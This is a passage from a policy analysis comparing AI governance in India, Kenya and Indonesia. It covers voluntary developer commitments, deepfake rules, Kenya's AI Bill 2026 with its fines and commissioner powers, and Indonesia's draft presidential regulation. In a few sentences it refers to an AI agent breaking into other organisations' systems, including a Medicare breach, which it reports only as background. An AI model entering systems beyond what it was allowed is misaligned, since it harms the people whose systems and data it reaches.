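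The Guidelines also make the institute responsible for representing India in the international network of safety institutes, which India has not joined. Joining would cost little and give Indian testers a say in exercises like the 2025 test of agents in Hindi, but it would not give the institute any power over developers.

### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, at the summit India hosted, the government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture*, an analysis by the American consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the companies that joined, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket. The list includes no Chinese developer, though it may be incomplete.

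The companies voluntarily promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their AI systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to strengthen the testing of AI systems in under-represented languages and cultures. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes two reactions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control, which delegates had discussed urgently in the corridors.

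Outsiders can check whether a company has published a usage report or a set of test results in Tamil, but they will find it harder to tell whether the company has kept its promise, because the published summaries give no deadline, minimum number of languages or pass mark. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that companies remain free to choose their tools and evaluation methods.

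Progress since February is also hard to measure because some of the work began earlier. Anthropic had been publishing reports on how people use Claude since early 2025, and in November 2025 OpenAI released a set of questions about Indian culture in twelve languages. New reports of the same kind would fulfil the pledges without showing that the pledges had changed anything. Better evidence would be a company doing something it had never done before, such as publishing how often its newest model refuses dangerous requests in Telugu.

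The next table compares the two pledges with a legal duty to be tested, which India does not have.

| | Pledge to share usage data | Pledge on languages | Duty to be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| What India learns | What people use AI for | How well a model works in some Indian languages | What the model can do and how well its safeguards hold |
| Who chooses the method | The company | The company, working with governments and local groups | A public tester |
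| When India learns it | After people have used the model | Whenever the company publishes | Before release, if the law says so |
| What happens if the company stops | Criticism | Criticism | A fine or a suspension |

Usage data can help a labour ministry plan training for call-centre workers, but it is a poor way to find rare dangers. Suppose Indians have 10 million conversations with a model in a month, and 100 of them are attempts to attack a bank. Those attempts make up 0.001 per cent of the conversations, so a report that left out categories below 0.1 per cent would omit them.

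The language pledge is closer to a safety test, but a company could fulfil it by checking whether its model answers school mathematics questions correctly in Marathi. Better performance in a language can make a model more dangerous in that language, as Canada's testers expect with Farsi. India would learn more if companies agreed to test for fraud, medical advice and cyberattacks too, and gave the Safety Institute the questions and answers as well as the scores.

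### Rules that already bind companies

India's strictest AI rules concern fake images, audio and video. Amendments to the IT Rules took effect on 20 February 2026, the day after the government announced the commitments. A service that lets people create realistic synthetic media must label the result and, where technically feasible, embed a permanent marker that identifies it. Large social networks must ask users whether a post is synthetic and check their answers. The government dropped an earlier proposal that labels cover at least a tenth of an image.

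The amendments also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its legal immunity for what its users post. Large social networks must also employ a compliance officer who lives in India, so the government has someone to hold responsible. Neither duty depends on how a developer trained its model. A company that sells a chatbot but runs no social network may not need such an officer.

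In 2022, India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, issued directions that come closer to addressing frontier risks. They require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep system logs for 180 days. Ravindran and colleagues say these duties cover AI systems built into cloud services, financial technology and critical infrastructure. If the six-hour deadline had applied to OpenAI and the company had complied, Australia would have received notice of the Medicare breach about a month earlier.

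It is uncertain whether the directions would cover a developer in OpenAI's position. They apply to a wide range of companies, but organisations usually report attacks on their own systems. CERT-In could clarify that a company must also report when its AI agent enters someone else's system in India. That would probably be quicker than a new statute, although a developer could challenge it in court.

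Banks may soon have duties that indirectly affect AI developers. In August 2025 a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published proposals known as FREE-AI. As the Guidelines summarise them, a bank's board would approve and annually review an AI policy that covers the bank's suppliers. Banks would also prepare for attacks on AI models and report failures such as biased or unexplained decisions, using procedures that depend on how serious the failure is. The committee wanted regulators to tolerate a first or isolated mistake.

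These are proposals until the central bank writes them into its rules. If it does, a bank that uses Claude or GPT would have to show that it had examined the supplier, and would have a reason to ask Anthropic or OpenAI for test results. The central bank could help small banks, which have little bargaining power, by collecting one set of answers from each developer that they could all use.

### The promise of a law

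The government began to change its position after the agent incidents of 2026. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that on 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes. On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warrant a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Months earlier, the government had said that India did not yet need a law covering all sectors.

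The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). This is plausible, since a paper drafted in early October would have missed important advances. But frontier models will keep changing, so the same reason could justify a delay every month. The ministry could consult now on duties that don't depend on a particular model, such as reporting incidents and sharing test results.

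Individual members of parliament have introduced AI bills. One from December 2025, by Bharti Pardhi of the governing party, would create an ethics committee and fines for misuse. Bills from individual members can start a debate but hardly ever become law, and Parliament last passed one in 1970. A binding duty on developers will almost certainly need a government bill.

People in Indian industry disagree about what a law should cover. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, whose company AiEnsured tests AI systems, told Business Standard that India needs a regulator with the power to demand tests, investigate incidents and delay the release of an unsafe frontier model. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, would leave models to voluntary rules and regulate their use in fields such as hiring, credit and insurance. He would reconsider if an Indian company trained a frontier model or if a deployed system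 caused systemic harm in India.

Mangalwedhe's plan fits what India can enforce most easily. But under his second condition, the government would begin to regulate models only after the kind of disaster that testing is meant to prevent. Padmanabhuni's regulator could act earlier, though his company might gain business from compulsory testing. A regulator with the power to delay releases would again need officials who can judge a model. India lacked such officials in March 2024, and it is unclear whether it has enough now.

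### Bargaining with and without a statute

The argument for keeping terms voluntary rests partly on India's bargaining power. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, its engineers work for every major developer or build on its models, and developers need data in Indian languages. In private talks, officials can ask each company for what it can most easily give, such as early warnings from one and tests in Bengali from another. Under a statute, every company would face the same requirements and might do no more than meet them. The United States might also treat the statute as a trade barrier. Mangalwedhe adds that a broad law would burden Indian start-ups and foreign companies' many engineering offices in India.

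India has bargaining power, but it is easy to overestimate. Much of the investment the government celebrated at the February summit came from the Indian groups Reliance and Adani, which together pledged more than $200 billion over periods of seven years or more. That money gives India little influence over a developer in California. That same week, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. But the American export order four months later still covered Indians, and in July India was still in talks with the US government over access.

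Voluntary terms also last only as long as both sides want them. Britain's AI Security Institute had more expertise than India's and years of cooperation with developers, yet Anthropic withheld a model from it in 2026 after the US government asked to test it first. Commitments made to India could lapse for more ordinary reasons, such as a new chief executive or a cut in the budget for language testing. India would then have used up its influence to get a promise and would have to bargain again, perhaps when the company needed India less.

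A British statute might not have stopped the US government either, since a developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably obey its home government. But the US government has no obvious reason to object if a company tests its model in Hindi or reports a break-in to CERT-In. The main obstacle to demands like these is inconvenience to the company, which a legal duty can overcome.

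India could pass a law without wasting its bargaining power, and the size of its market would make the law easier to enforce, because a developer is less likely to leave India than Kenya over a fine. Anthropic has opened an office in Bengaluru, and OpenAI has agreed to use a data centre of the Indian company TCS, so a regulator has somewhere to deliver an order and may have assets to pursue. The threat of a law also helps officials to bargain, because companies may offer better terms now, hoping for a milder law later.

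India could start with a narrow duty on developers whose models Indian banks, hospitals or ministries use. These developers would give the Safety Institute their test results and let it run its own tests in Indian languages. Most start-ups would have no new obligations, because they build on other companies' models. The institute would need a permanent team to review the results before the duty took effect.

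## Kenya's bill and Indonesia's presidential regulation

In 2026 politicians in Kenya and Indonesia tried to write their countries' first binding rules specifically for AI. A Kenyan senator introduced a bill to create a regulator with wide powers, but a Senate committee advised against passing it. Indonesia's government chose a presidential regulation, which needs no vote in parliament, and finished drafting it in July. Experts had warned that it was unclear who would enforce it. Both countries have few officials who can judge an AI system, so both cases bear on whether a government should find such people before or after it passes rules.

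### The Kenyan commissioner's powers

Karen Nyamu, a senator from the governing party, sponsors Senate Bill 4 of 2026, which had its first reading on 2 April. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) explains the bill, and the law firm Oraro reproduces the text with comments.

The bill would create an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The Public Service Commission, which recruits for senior state posts, would send three candidates to the president, who would choose one and seek Parliament's approval. The Commissioner would serve a five-year term, renewable once. The Office could enter premises after reasonable notice, inspect AI systems and data, demand documents, summon witnesses and order a company to comply. It could also impose administrative fines, but only after regulations had set them.

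The Office would carry out audits itself. The bill does not provide for accredited outside auditors, so a Commissioner with too few staff could not delegate audits to approved firms unless later regulations allowed it.

The bill would require companies to assess high-risk systems before deploying them, but nobody would have to approve the assessment, and the longest prison term is two years. Some press reports describe a stricter bill, but the provisions they cite are not in the text. TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved “high-risk” AI deployment* (2026) quotes a ban on using high-risk systems without a commission's approval and a prison term of up to three years. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) mentions a separate AI Authority and fines based on turnover.

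The bill sorts AI systems into four classes: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. It bans systems in the first class. High-risk systems are those in critical sectors such as health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. The table shows the main duties of providers (the bill's word for developers) and deployers.

| Duty | Systems it covers | When | Who sees the result |
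|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and human rights impact assessment | High-risk | Before deployment | The Commissioner, for public-sector systems; otherwise nobody automatically |
| Records of inputs, training data, outputs and performance | High-risk | Kept for at least five years | The Commissioner, on demand |
| Compliance report by the provider | High-risk | Every year | The Commissioner, and the public except for confidential parts |
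| Disclosure of purpose, limits, automation and measures against bias | All | No date given | Users and people the system affects |
| Assessment of the effect on jobs | Any that is likely to affect employment | No date given | Nobody named |

A private bank could therefore assess its own lending system and not disclose the result until an inspector asked for it. The bill also imposes no duty to report serious incidents. If a hospital's diagnostic system failed in January, the Commissioner might first read about it in an annual report the following year. Kenya's 2018 cybercrime law does require operators of computer systems to report intrusions within 24 hours, but it is unclear whether that covers a developer abroad whose AI agent breaks into a Kenyan system.

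Nyamu's bill, unlike Brazil's, has no section on general-purpose models. It defines generative AI but uses the term again only in its definition of synthetic media. A frontier model that can find flaws in a bank's software would not count as high-risk unless regulations classified it that way.

### A law that waits for its regulator

The bill describes unacceptable systems only as posing "severe threats". TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* lists cognitive manipulation and government social scoring as examples, but these come from European law, not the bill. A high-risk system is likewise one that poses significant risks "as prescribed by regulations", which the minister for information and communications technology would write on the Commissioner's recommendation.

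Kenya's bill sets no starting date, so under the constitution it would take effect fourteen days after it was published as an Act, probably months before a Commissioner took office. Until then, nobody could be sure which systems were banned or high-risk, and prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone for deploying one.

EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes this design as an advantage because regulations can change as the technology does. This is a fair point, particularly for frontier models. The definition of high risk is broad enough that a minister could add models that can attack payment systems without having to wait for Parliament. But the Commissioner would need staff who understood such models well enough to recommend adding them.

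Kenya's earlier experience with data protection is probably the best Kenyan evidence for passing a rule before building the regulator to enforce it. The Data Protection Act took effect in November 2019, the first Data Commissioner took office a year later, and the main regulations followed in early 2022. In 2023 the Commissioner's office fined a digital lender and a school, among others, for misusing personal data. Enforcement was weak for about two years, but Kenya then had a working regulator, which it could not have staffed until a law created the office.

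An AI regulator would be harder to staff than a data protection office, and it would also need funding. In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a legal analysis for the University of Nairobi, Latif (2026) calls the funding "entirely inadequate" for an office that must audit systems across the economy, run test schemes for start-ups and educate the public. This is a prediction, because the bill names parliamentary allocations, grants and donations as sources but gives no amount. The office would need little money compared with Kenya's other AI plans. Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office* reports that the national AI strategy needs at least 152 billion shillings (nearly 1.2 billion dollars) by 2030, and one per cent of that would run an average safety institute for about a year.

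The text also contains mistakes that a defence lawyer could exploit. Clause 35 lists the offences, but the penalties apply to offences "under section 34", which is about public bodies and creates no offences. Another offence refers to the wrong clause for the assessment of effects on jobs. A judge might correct such obvious errors, but courts read criminal laws strictly, and Parliament can fix them more easily than a court can.

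### Fines for start-ups and for frontier developers

The maximum fine is 5 million shillings, which TechCabal converts to $38,000. It applies to deploying a banned system, deploying a high-risk system without the required assessment, and spreading harmful fakes of a person without their consent. The court can add up to two years in prison. Obstructing the Office, giving it false information or failing to submit a required report carries a fine of up to 1 million shillings (about $7,600) and up to six months in prison.

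OpenAI's sales were running at about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025. At that rate, it takes in $38,000, the larger fine, in about a minute. The smaller fine, $7,600, would matter more to a Commissioner who wanted a developer's test results, and OpenAI takes in that amount in about twelve seconds. Even if Kenya were certain to collect the fine, a developer would save money by refusing to provide the documents whenever they cost more than $7,600 to prepare.

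The maximum fine equals half the annual revenue of a Kenyan start-up with sales of 10 million shillings a year. The Data Protection Act handles this better because it limits a company's fine to 5 million shillings or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is lower, so the same start-up would owe at most 100,000 shillings. But that rule also caps fines for large developers at 5 million shillings, whereas the EU uses "whichever is higher" for them. Kenya could use a percentage for small companies and a much higher limit for large ones, though it would still have to collect the fines.

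The prison terms have the same imbalance. Directors and officers who knew of an offence and did not take proper care to prevent it would also be guilty. A founder in Nairobi would take that seriously, but an executive in San Francisco would have little to fear unless they travelled to Kenya.

### Whether the bill reaches developers abroad

Latif's main criticism is that the bill governs Kenyan deployers but not the foreign companies whose models they use. In one example, a Kenyan hospital uses a diagnostic tool built on a model that a company trained in the United States and adjusted in Ireland. The Kenyan company that supplies the tool must meet the duties for high-risk systems, but the foreign developer has none, even though its choices determined what the model can detect.

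Latif slightly overstates the point. The bill defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system and "places it on the market" under their own name, and it does not require the provider to be in Kenya. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Kenyans under its own name, so a Commissioner could argue that it must at least disclose the chatbot's purpose and limits. The bill would be harder to apply to a developer that only supplies a model to Kenyan companies, because it regulates systems and does not mention models.

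The bill would be stronger if it specified whether it applies to foreign companies. Kenya's Data Protection Act expressly covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya, so a court might conclude that the AI bill, which has no such provision, does not apply abroad. Latif recommends learning from South Korea, whose law covers foreign operators with Korean users. TechCabal reports that Angola wants jurisdiction over any AI system that affects its citizens, wherever its developer is.

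Even a clearly worded law would be hard to enforce. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Introduces an AI Bill That Proposes an AI Commissioner*, argues that Kenya cannot make foreign developers open their systems to an audit and can only regulate how those systems are used in Kenya. Kenya has been more successful with companies that have people and equipment in the country. In 2023 it suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that gave people cryptocurrency in return for scans of their irises. In 2025 the High Court ordered the project to delete the data. Worldcoin had scanners in Nairobi shopping centres that the police could seize, but a developer can serve Kenyan users from California without any equipment in Kenya.

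The gap makes record-keeping difficult for Kenyan deployers. Both providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep records of training datasets for five years. Jacaranda Health can keep records of the data it used to adapt Llama, but only Meta knows exactly what went into the original model. A bank that uses Claude has even less information. Failing to keep these records is not one of the listed offences, but the Commissioner could order a deployer to produce documents it cannot get.

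Parliament could fix this by requiring deployers to keep the records they control and to ask the developer for a standard set of documents covering the rest. The Commissioner could negotiate that set once for all deployers.

### The objections to the bill

TechCabal describes Kenya's bill as "borrowing heavily" from the EU's AI Act, and Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that some people in technology policy thought Kenya's approach premature and too dependent on foreign regulatory models. According to The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*, Nyamu answered in a radio interview that existing laws were written too early to deal with AI and that Kenya needs "international-based practice".

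The bill's risk classes follow Europe's, but the drafters added agriculture to the high-risk sectors and required companies to assess the effect on jobs, both of which suit Kenya. Other parts seem to come from Kenya's own data protection law, since a clause on the Office's budget still mentions the "Data Commissioner". More seriously, the drafters left out Europe's chapter on general-purpose models, which covers frontier developers most directly.

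A second complaint is that the bill gives one office too much power. TechCabal says people in policy circles have nicknamed the office the "digital sheriff". The Commissioner would recommend the risk classes, inspect companies, issue orders and set up the process for appealing those orders. Defenders can point to the open recruitment, Parliament's vote, the duty to act fairly and an advisory committee with members from business and civil society. Companies could also go to court.

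The government's influence over the Commissioner may be a greater danger. The same minister would write the regulations, receive the Office's budget and could recommend that the president dismiss the Commissioner, though only on grounds such as misconduct or incompetence. Kenya votes in August 2027, and politicians would have reason to want a friendly Commissioner because the bill makes it a crime to spread AI-made images of someone without consent if they are likely to cause "misinformation" or defamation. Regulations may create exceptions for legitimate uses, but until they do, a satirical video of a politician could be a criminal offence.

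The committee worried most about start-ups. According to Ngugi, it thought heavy fines, criminal charges and constant paperwork would drive local developers out of a young market. HapaKenya's *Kenya's proposed AI bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026) reports similar complaints that the bill is vague, punitive and bureaucratic. Oraro, however, calls the penalties "reasonable and proportionate". Supporters can add that the strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems and that start-ups could test products under supervision in a regulatory sandbox.

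The limit to high-risk systems may not help Kenyan start-ups much. Ngugi says they mostly adapt open-source tools for agriculture, health care, lending and education, and the bill treats all of these sectors as high-risk. A regulation could narrow the class, for example to systems that refuse loans or recommend treatment, and leave out those that forecast rain for farmers. Kenya could address much of the rest of the complaint by lowering fines for small companies, without abandoning the bill.

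### The national strategy, the court and the committee

Kenya's government had already decided to delay legislation when Nyamu introduced the bill. The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030*, which the technology ministry launched in March 2025, mainly covers infrastructure, data and research. It calls for a national policy and non-binding rules first, and an Act later, "as AI matures in Kenya", according to *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The strategy also calls for sandboxes to test which rules work.

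Three activists, John Wangai, Anthony Manyara and Peter Agoro, asked the High Court to stop the government from using high-risk AI without adequate law, arguing that this threatens constitutional rights. In early February 2026 Judge Edward Muriithi agreed that the case was urgent but refused to order a halt before hearing the government. Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent* reports that he cited the request's "wide reach". He set a hearing for 19 February, the same day Parliament published Nyamu's bill.

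iAfrica dates the order 6 February and mentions it as background to the bill without adding that the judge refused the main request. Nairobi Leo gives the date as 5 February. On either date, the order did not tell Parliament to pass a law, and there is no sign that the court has since stopped the government from using any system.

Meanwhile, the government pursued its own plan. On 30 June the cabinet created a standing committee on AI, which President William Ruto's office expects to coordinate policy across ministries. The technology ministry took public comments on a draft national policy from 21 July to 4 August. CIPIT reports that the draft proposes a steering committee, working groups and a council established by law, while existing regulators would do much of the work. It does not include the single commissioner Nyamu wants.

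Britain is helping to write this policy. iAfrica reports that the British High Commission in Nairobi supports the process, which the ministry leads and KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy group, carries out. Foreign help gives Kenya expertise it would otherwise have to pay for, and nothing suggests Britain dictated the contents. But Kenyans who dislike the bill because it resembles European law may have similar doubts about this alternative, since it also has foreign backing. The ministry could address those doubts by publishing what the British advisers propose.

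The Senate's technology committee was due to report on the bill by 2 May. In October, Ngugi wrote that the committee had rejected it. On 4 December, Whitehead reported that the committee wants the Senate to wait until Kenya has a national policy (*Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 2026). Senators could still ignore this advice, but the National Assembly would also have to pass the bill. Unless both houses pass it before the 2027 election, its supporters will have to start again in a new Parliament.

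The committee's concern about penalties justifies amending the bill but not delaying it. Its argument about policy is a stronger reason to wait, because a Commissioner created now might clash with the council the government is planning. But the strategy gives no test for when AI has matured enough in Kenya, so the wait has no obvious end. The committee could have asked the ministry to finish the policy by a fixed date and then brought the bill back in a simpler form.

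### Indonesia's path from ethics to regulation

Indonesia began with advice in December 2023, when its communications minister issued Circular Letter No. 9. The letter asked companies and public bodies to follow ethical values such as inclusiveness, security, transparency and the protection of personal data. Such a circular sets out what a ministry expects but does not create new penalties.

The government then worked on two presidential regulations, one on the national AI roadmap and the other on the safe and ethical use of AI. A ministry official told VOI that the two had different but complementary purposes, and that the roadmap was meant to foster innovation. *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move* (Juwita, 2025) reports that the government had planned to issue the regulation in 2025 but postponed it to early 2026.

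The lawyers Fitrianggraeni and Putri describe the ethics draft as an attempt to formalise the values in the 2023 circular and clarify who is responsible for what. According to Mondaq, a version dated 27 January 2026 covers data providers, developers, system providers, operators and the businesses that use AI in each sector. By naming developers separately, the draft covers more of the supply chain than Kenya's bill does. *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* (Kuniawan, 2026) reports that the draft would also require labels on AI-made content and safeguards that increase with the risk.

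The roadmap, which runs from 2026 to 2029, is mostly about growth and includes changes to school curricula and AI-based skills training. Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026), based on a draft from June, says the government wants to use AI in programmes such as its $15 billion free-meals scheme and believes the strategy could raise economic output by 12 per cent by 2030. Using AI on this scale will make the government one of the country's largest deployers, so strict rules would burden its own programmes first.

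On 28 July Nezar Patria, the deputy communications minister, said the draft on the roadmap and ethics had passed review by other ministries and was awaiting the president's approval. He added that a dedicated AI law would follow, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026). It is unclear whether President Prabowo Subianto has since signed the regulation.

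### What a presidential regulation can impose

A presidential regulation is binding, but Indonesian law limits what it can contain. Law 12 of 2011, which governs lawmaking, ranks presidential regulations below statutes and government regulations. A presidential regulation may implement one of these higher rules or organise the government's own work. Only statutes and regional regulations may create criminal penalties, so a presidential regulation on AI cannot introduce prison sentences for a developer's managers. Fines and other administrative penalties generally need a basis in a higher law. The Supreme Court can also annul a regulation that contradicts a statute.

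Indonesia already has statutes that a presidential regulation on AI could build on. Under a 2024 amendment to its law on electronic information, the government can order the operator of an online service to change its system, and can fine or block an operator that refuses. The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 allows fines of up to 2 per cent of annual revenue and covers companies abroad whose processing has legal effects in Indonesia. The regulation could explain how officials should use these powers when a chatbot leaks personal data or an image generator omits its labels.

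Neither law requires developers to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before release. The president could ask for such tests, but a developer that refused might argue that no statute allows a penalty. That is the strongest reason for the later law that Nezar promised.

A presidential regulation is better suited to controlling the government itself. Prabowo could order every ministry to buy only AI systems whose suppliers have handed over their test results and named a contact in Indonesia. If the free-meals scheme used a frontier model to plan deliveries, the model's developer could lose a valuable customer by not complying. The officials who sign the contracts could check whether the documents had arrived.

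### The execution gap

Kuniawan reports that experts broadly welcomed the Indonesian draft but warned of an "execution gap" between the government's ambition and its institutions' readiness. They were concerned about unclear definitions of risk, overlapping duties and unresolved authority to enforce the rules. Four months earlier, according to Juwita, officials were already debating how each ministry would turn broad policy into rules within its own field.

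If a bank's chatbot gave customers' details to a fraudster, the communications ministry could investigate because it oversees online services, the financial regulator because it oversees the bank, and a third authority under the data protection law. All three might investigate, or each might leave it to the others. The regulation could avoid this by giving the lead to the financial regulator for banks, the health ministry for hospitals, and the communications ministry for services that belong to no sector.

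Indonesia's data protection law shows the risk of passing rules before there is an agency to enforce them. Parliament passed the law in September 2022, and companies had two years to comply after it took effect that October. When that period ended, the government had still not set up the agency. Kenya also passed its data protection law before it had a regulator, but it appointed a Commissioner within about a year, so the order of these steps cannot explain the difference. Kenya's law created the office itself, while Indonesia's left the president to establish the agency later.

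Indonesia's communications ministry can act quickly when the remedy is simple, as it did when it blocked Grok over fake pornographic images. It didn't need an AI regulation to do that, or expertise in machine learning to tell that the images were pornographic. Deciding whether a model's safeguards match its risk takes much more skill, so the ministry may be ready to enforce a labelling rule years before it can enforce safeguard requirements.

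### Rules for local users and for foreign developers

Most provisions in both countries would affect local users first. The table assumes that Kenya passes the bill as published and that Indonesia keeps the measures in the January draft.

| Provision | Effect on local users | Effect on a frontier developer abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya: assessment before deployment | Binds banks, hospitals and ministries with high-risk systems | Only if it sells a high-risk system under its own name |
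| Kenya: disclosure to users | Binds every organisation that deploys AI | Probably applies to a chatbot it sells to Kenyans |
| Kenya: demands for records | The Commissioner can inspect, demand documents and order compliance | Hard to enforce, with a fine of at most 1 million shillings for obstruction |
| Indonesia: labels on AI-made content | Binds businesses that use AI to make content | Easy to meet, and the ministry can block a service that refuses |
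| Indonesia: safeguards that increase with risk | Depends on who enforces them in each sector | The draft names developers, but any penalty needs another law |

A foreign developer could comply with all of these provisions by changing its product or paperwork in one country. None clearly requires it to train a model differently or delay a release.

One official can check compliance with some of these rules, such as whether a developer has named a contact, sent its existing safety reports or labelled its images. Kenya and Indonesia could adopt such duties now, and the reports would help their staff learn what to look for. Kenya's small testing team has already judged models' answers in Swahili. A Commissioner could use that experience from the first day, although the bill doesn't mention the team.

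Rules that depend on technical judgement can mislead people if the regulator has no staff to apply them. If a developer submits an assessment of cyberattack risk and the regulator doesn't respond, the developer can tell customers that it has complied with Kenyan law. Hospitals may then trust the model more than they would have without the rule. A legislature can avoid this by creating and funding the office at once, but delaying the harder duties until the office has hired people who can review what developers submit. It should also set a final date for those duties to take effect, because a government that dislikes them could otherwise delay them forever by hiring nobody.

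Kenya's bill creates the office but guarantees it no money and sets no timetable for the regulations. Indonesia's regulation could assign the work to existing ministries as soon as the president signs it. If it does not put one of them in charge, the communications ministry will probably enforce the rules by blocking services, the tool it knows best. That worked against Grok, but it would be an excessive response to a missing label and would not show officials what a model can do.
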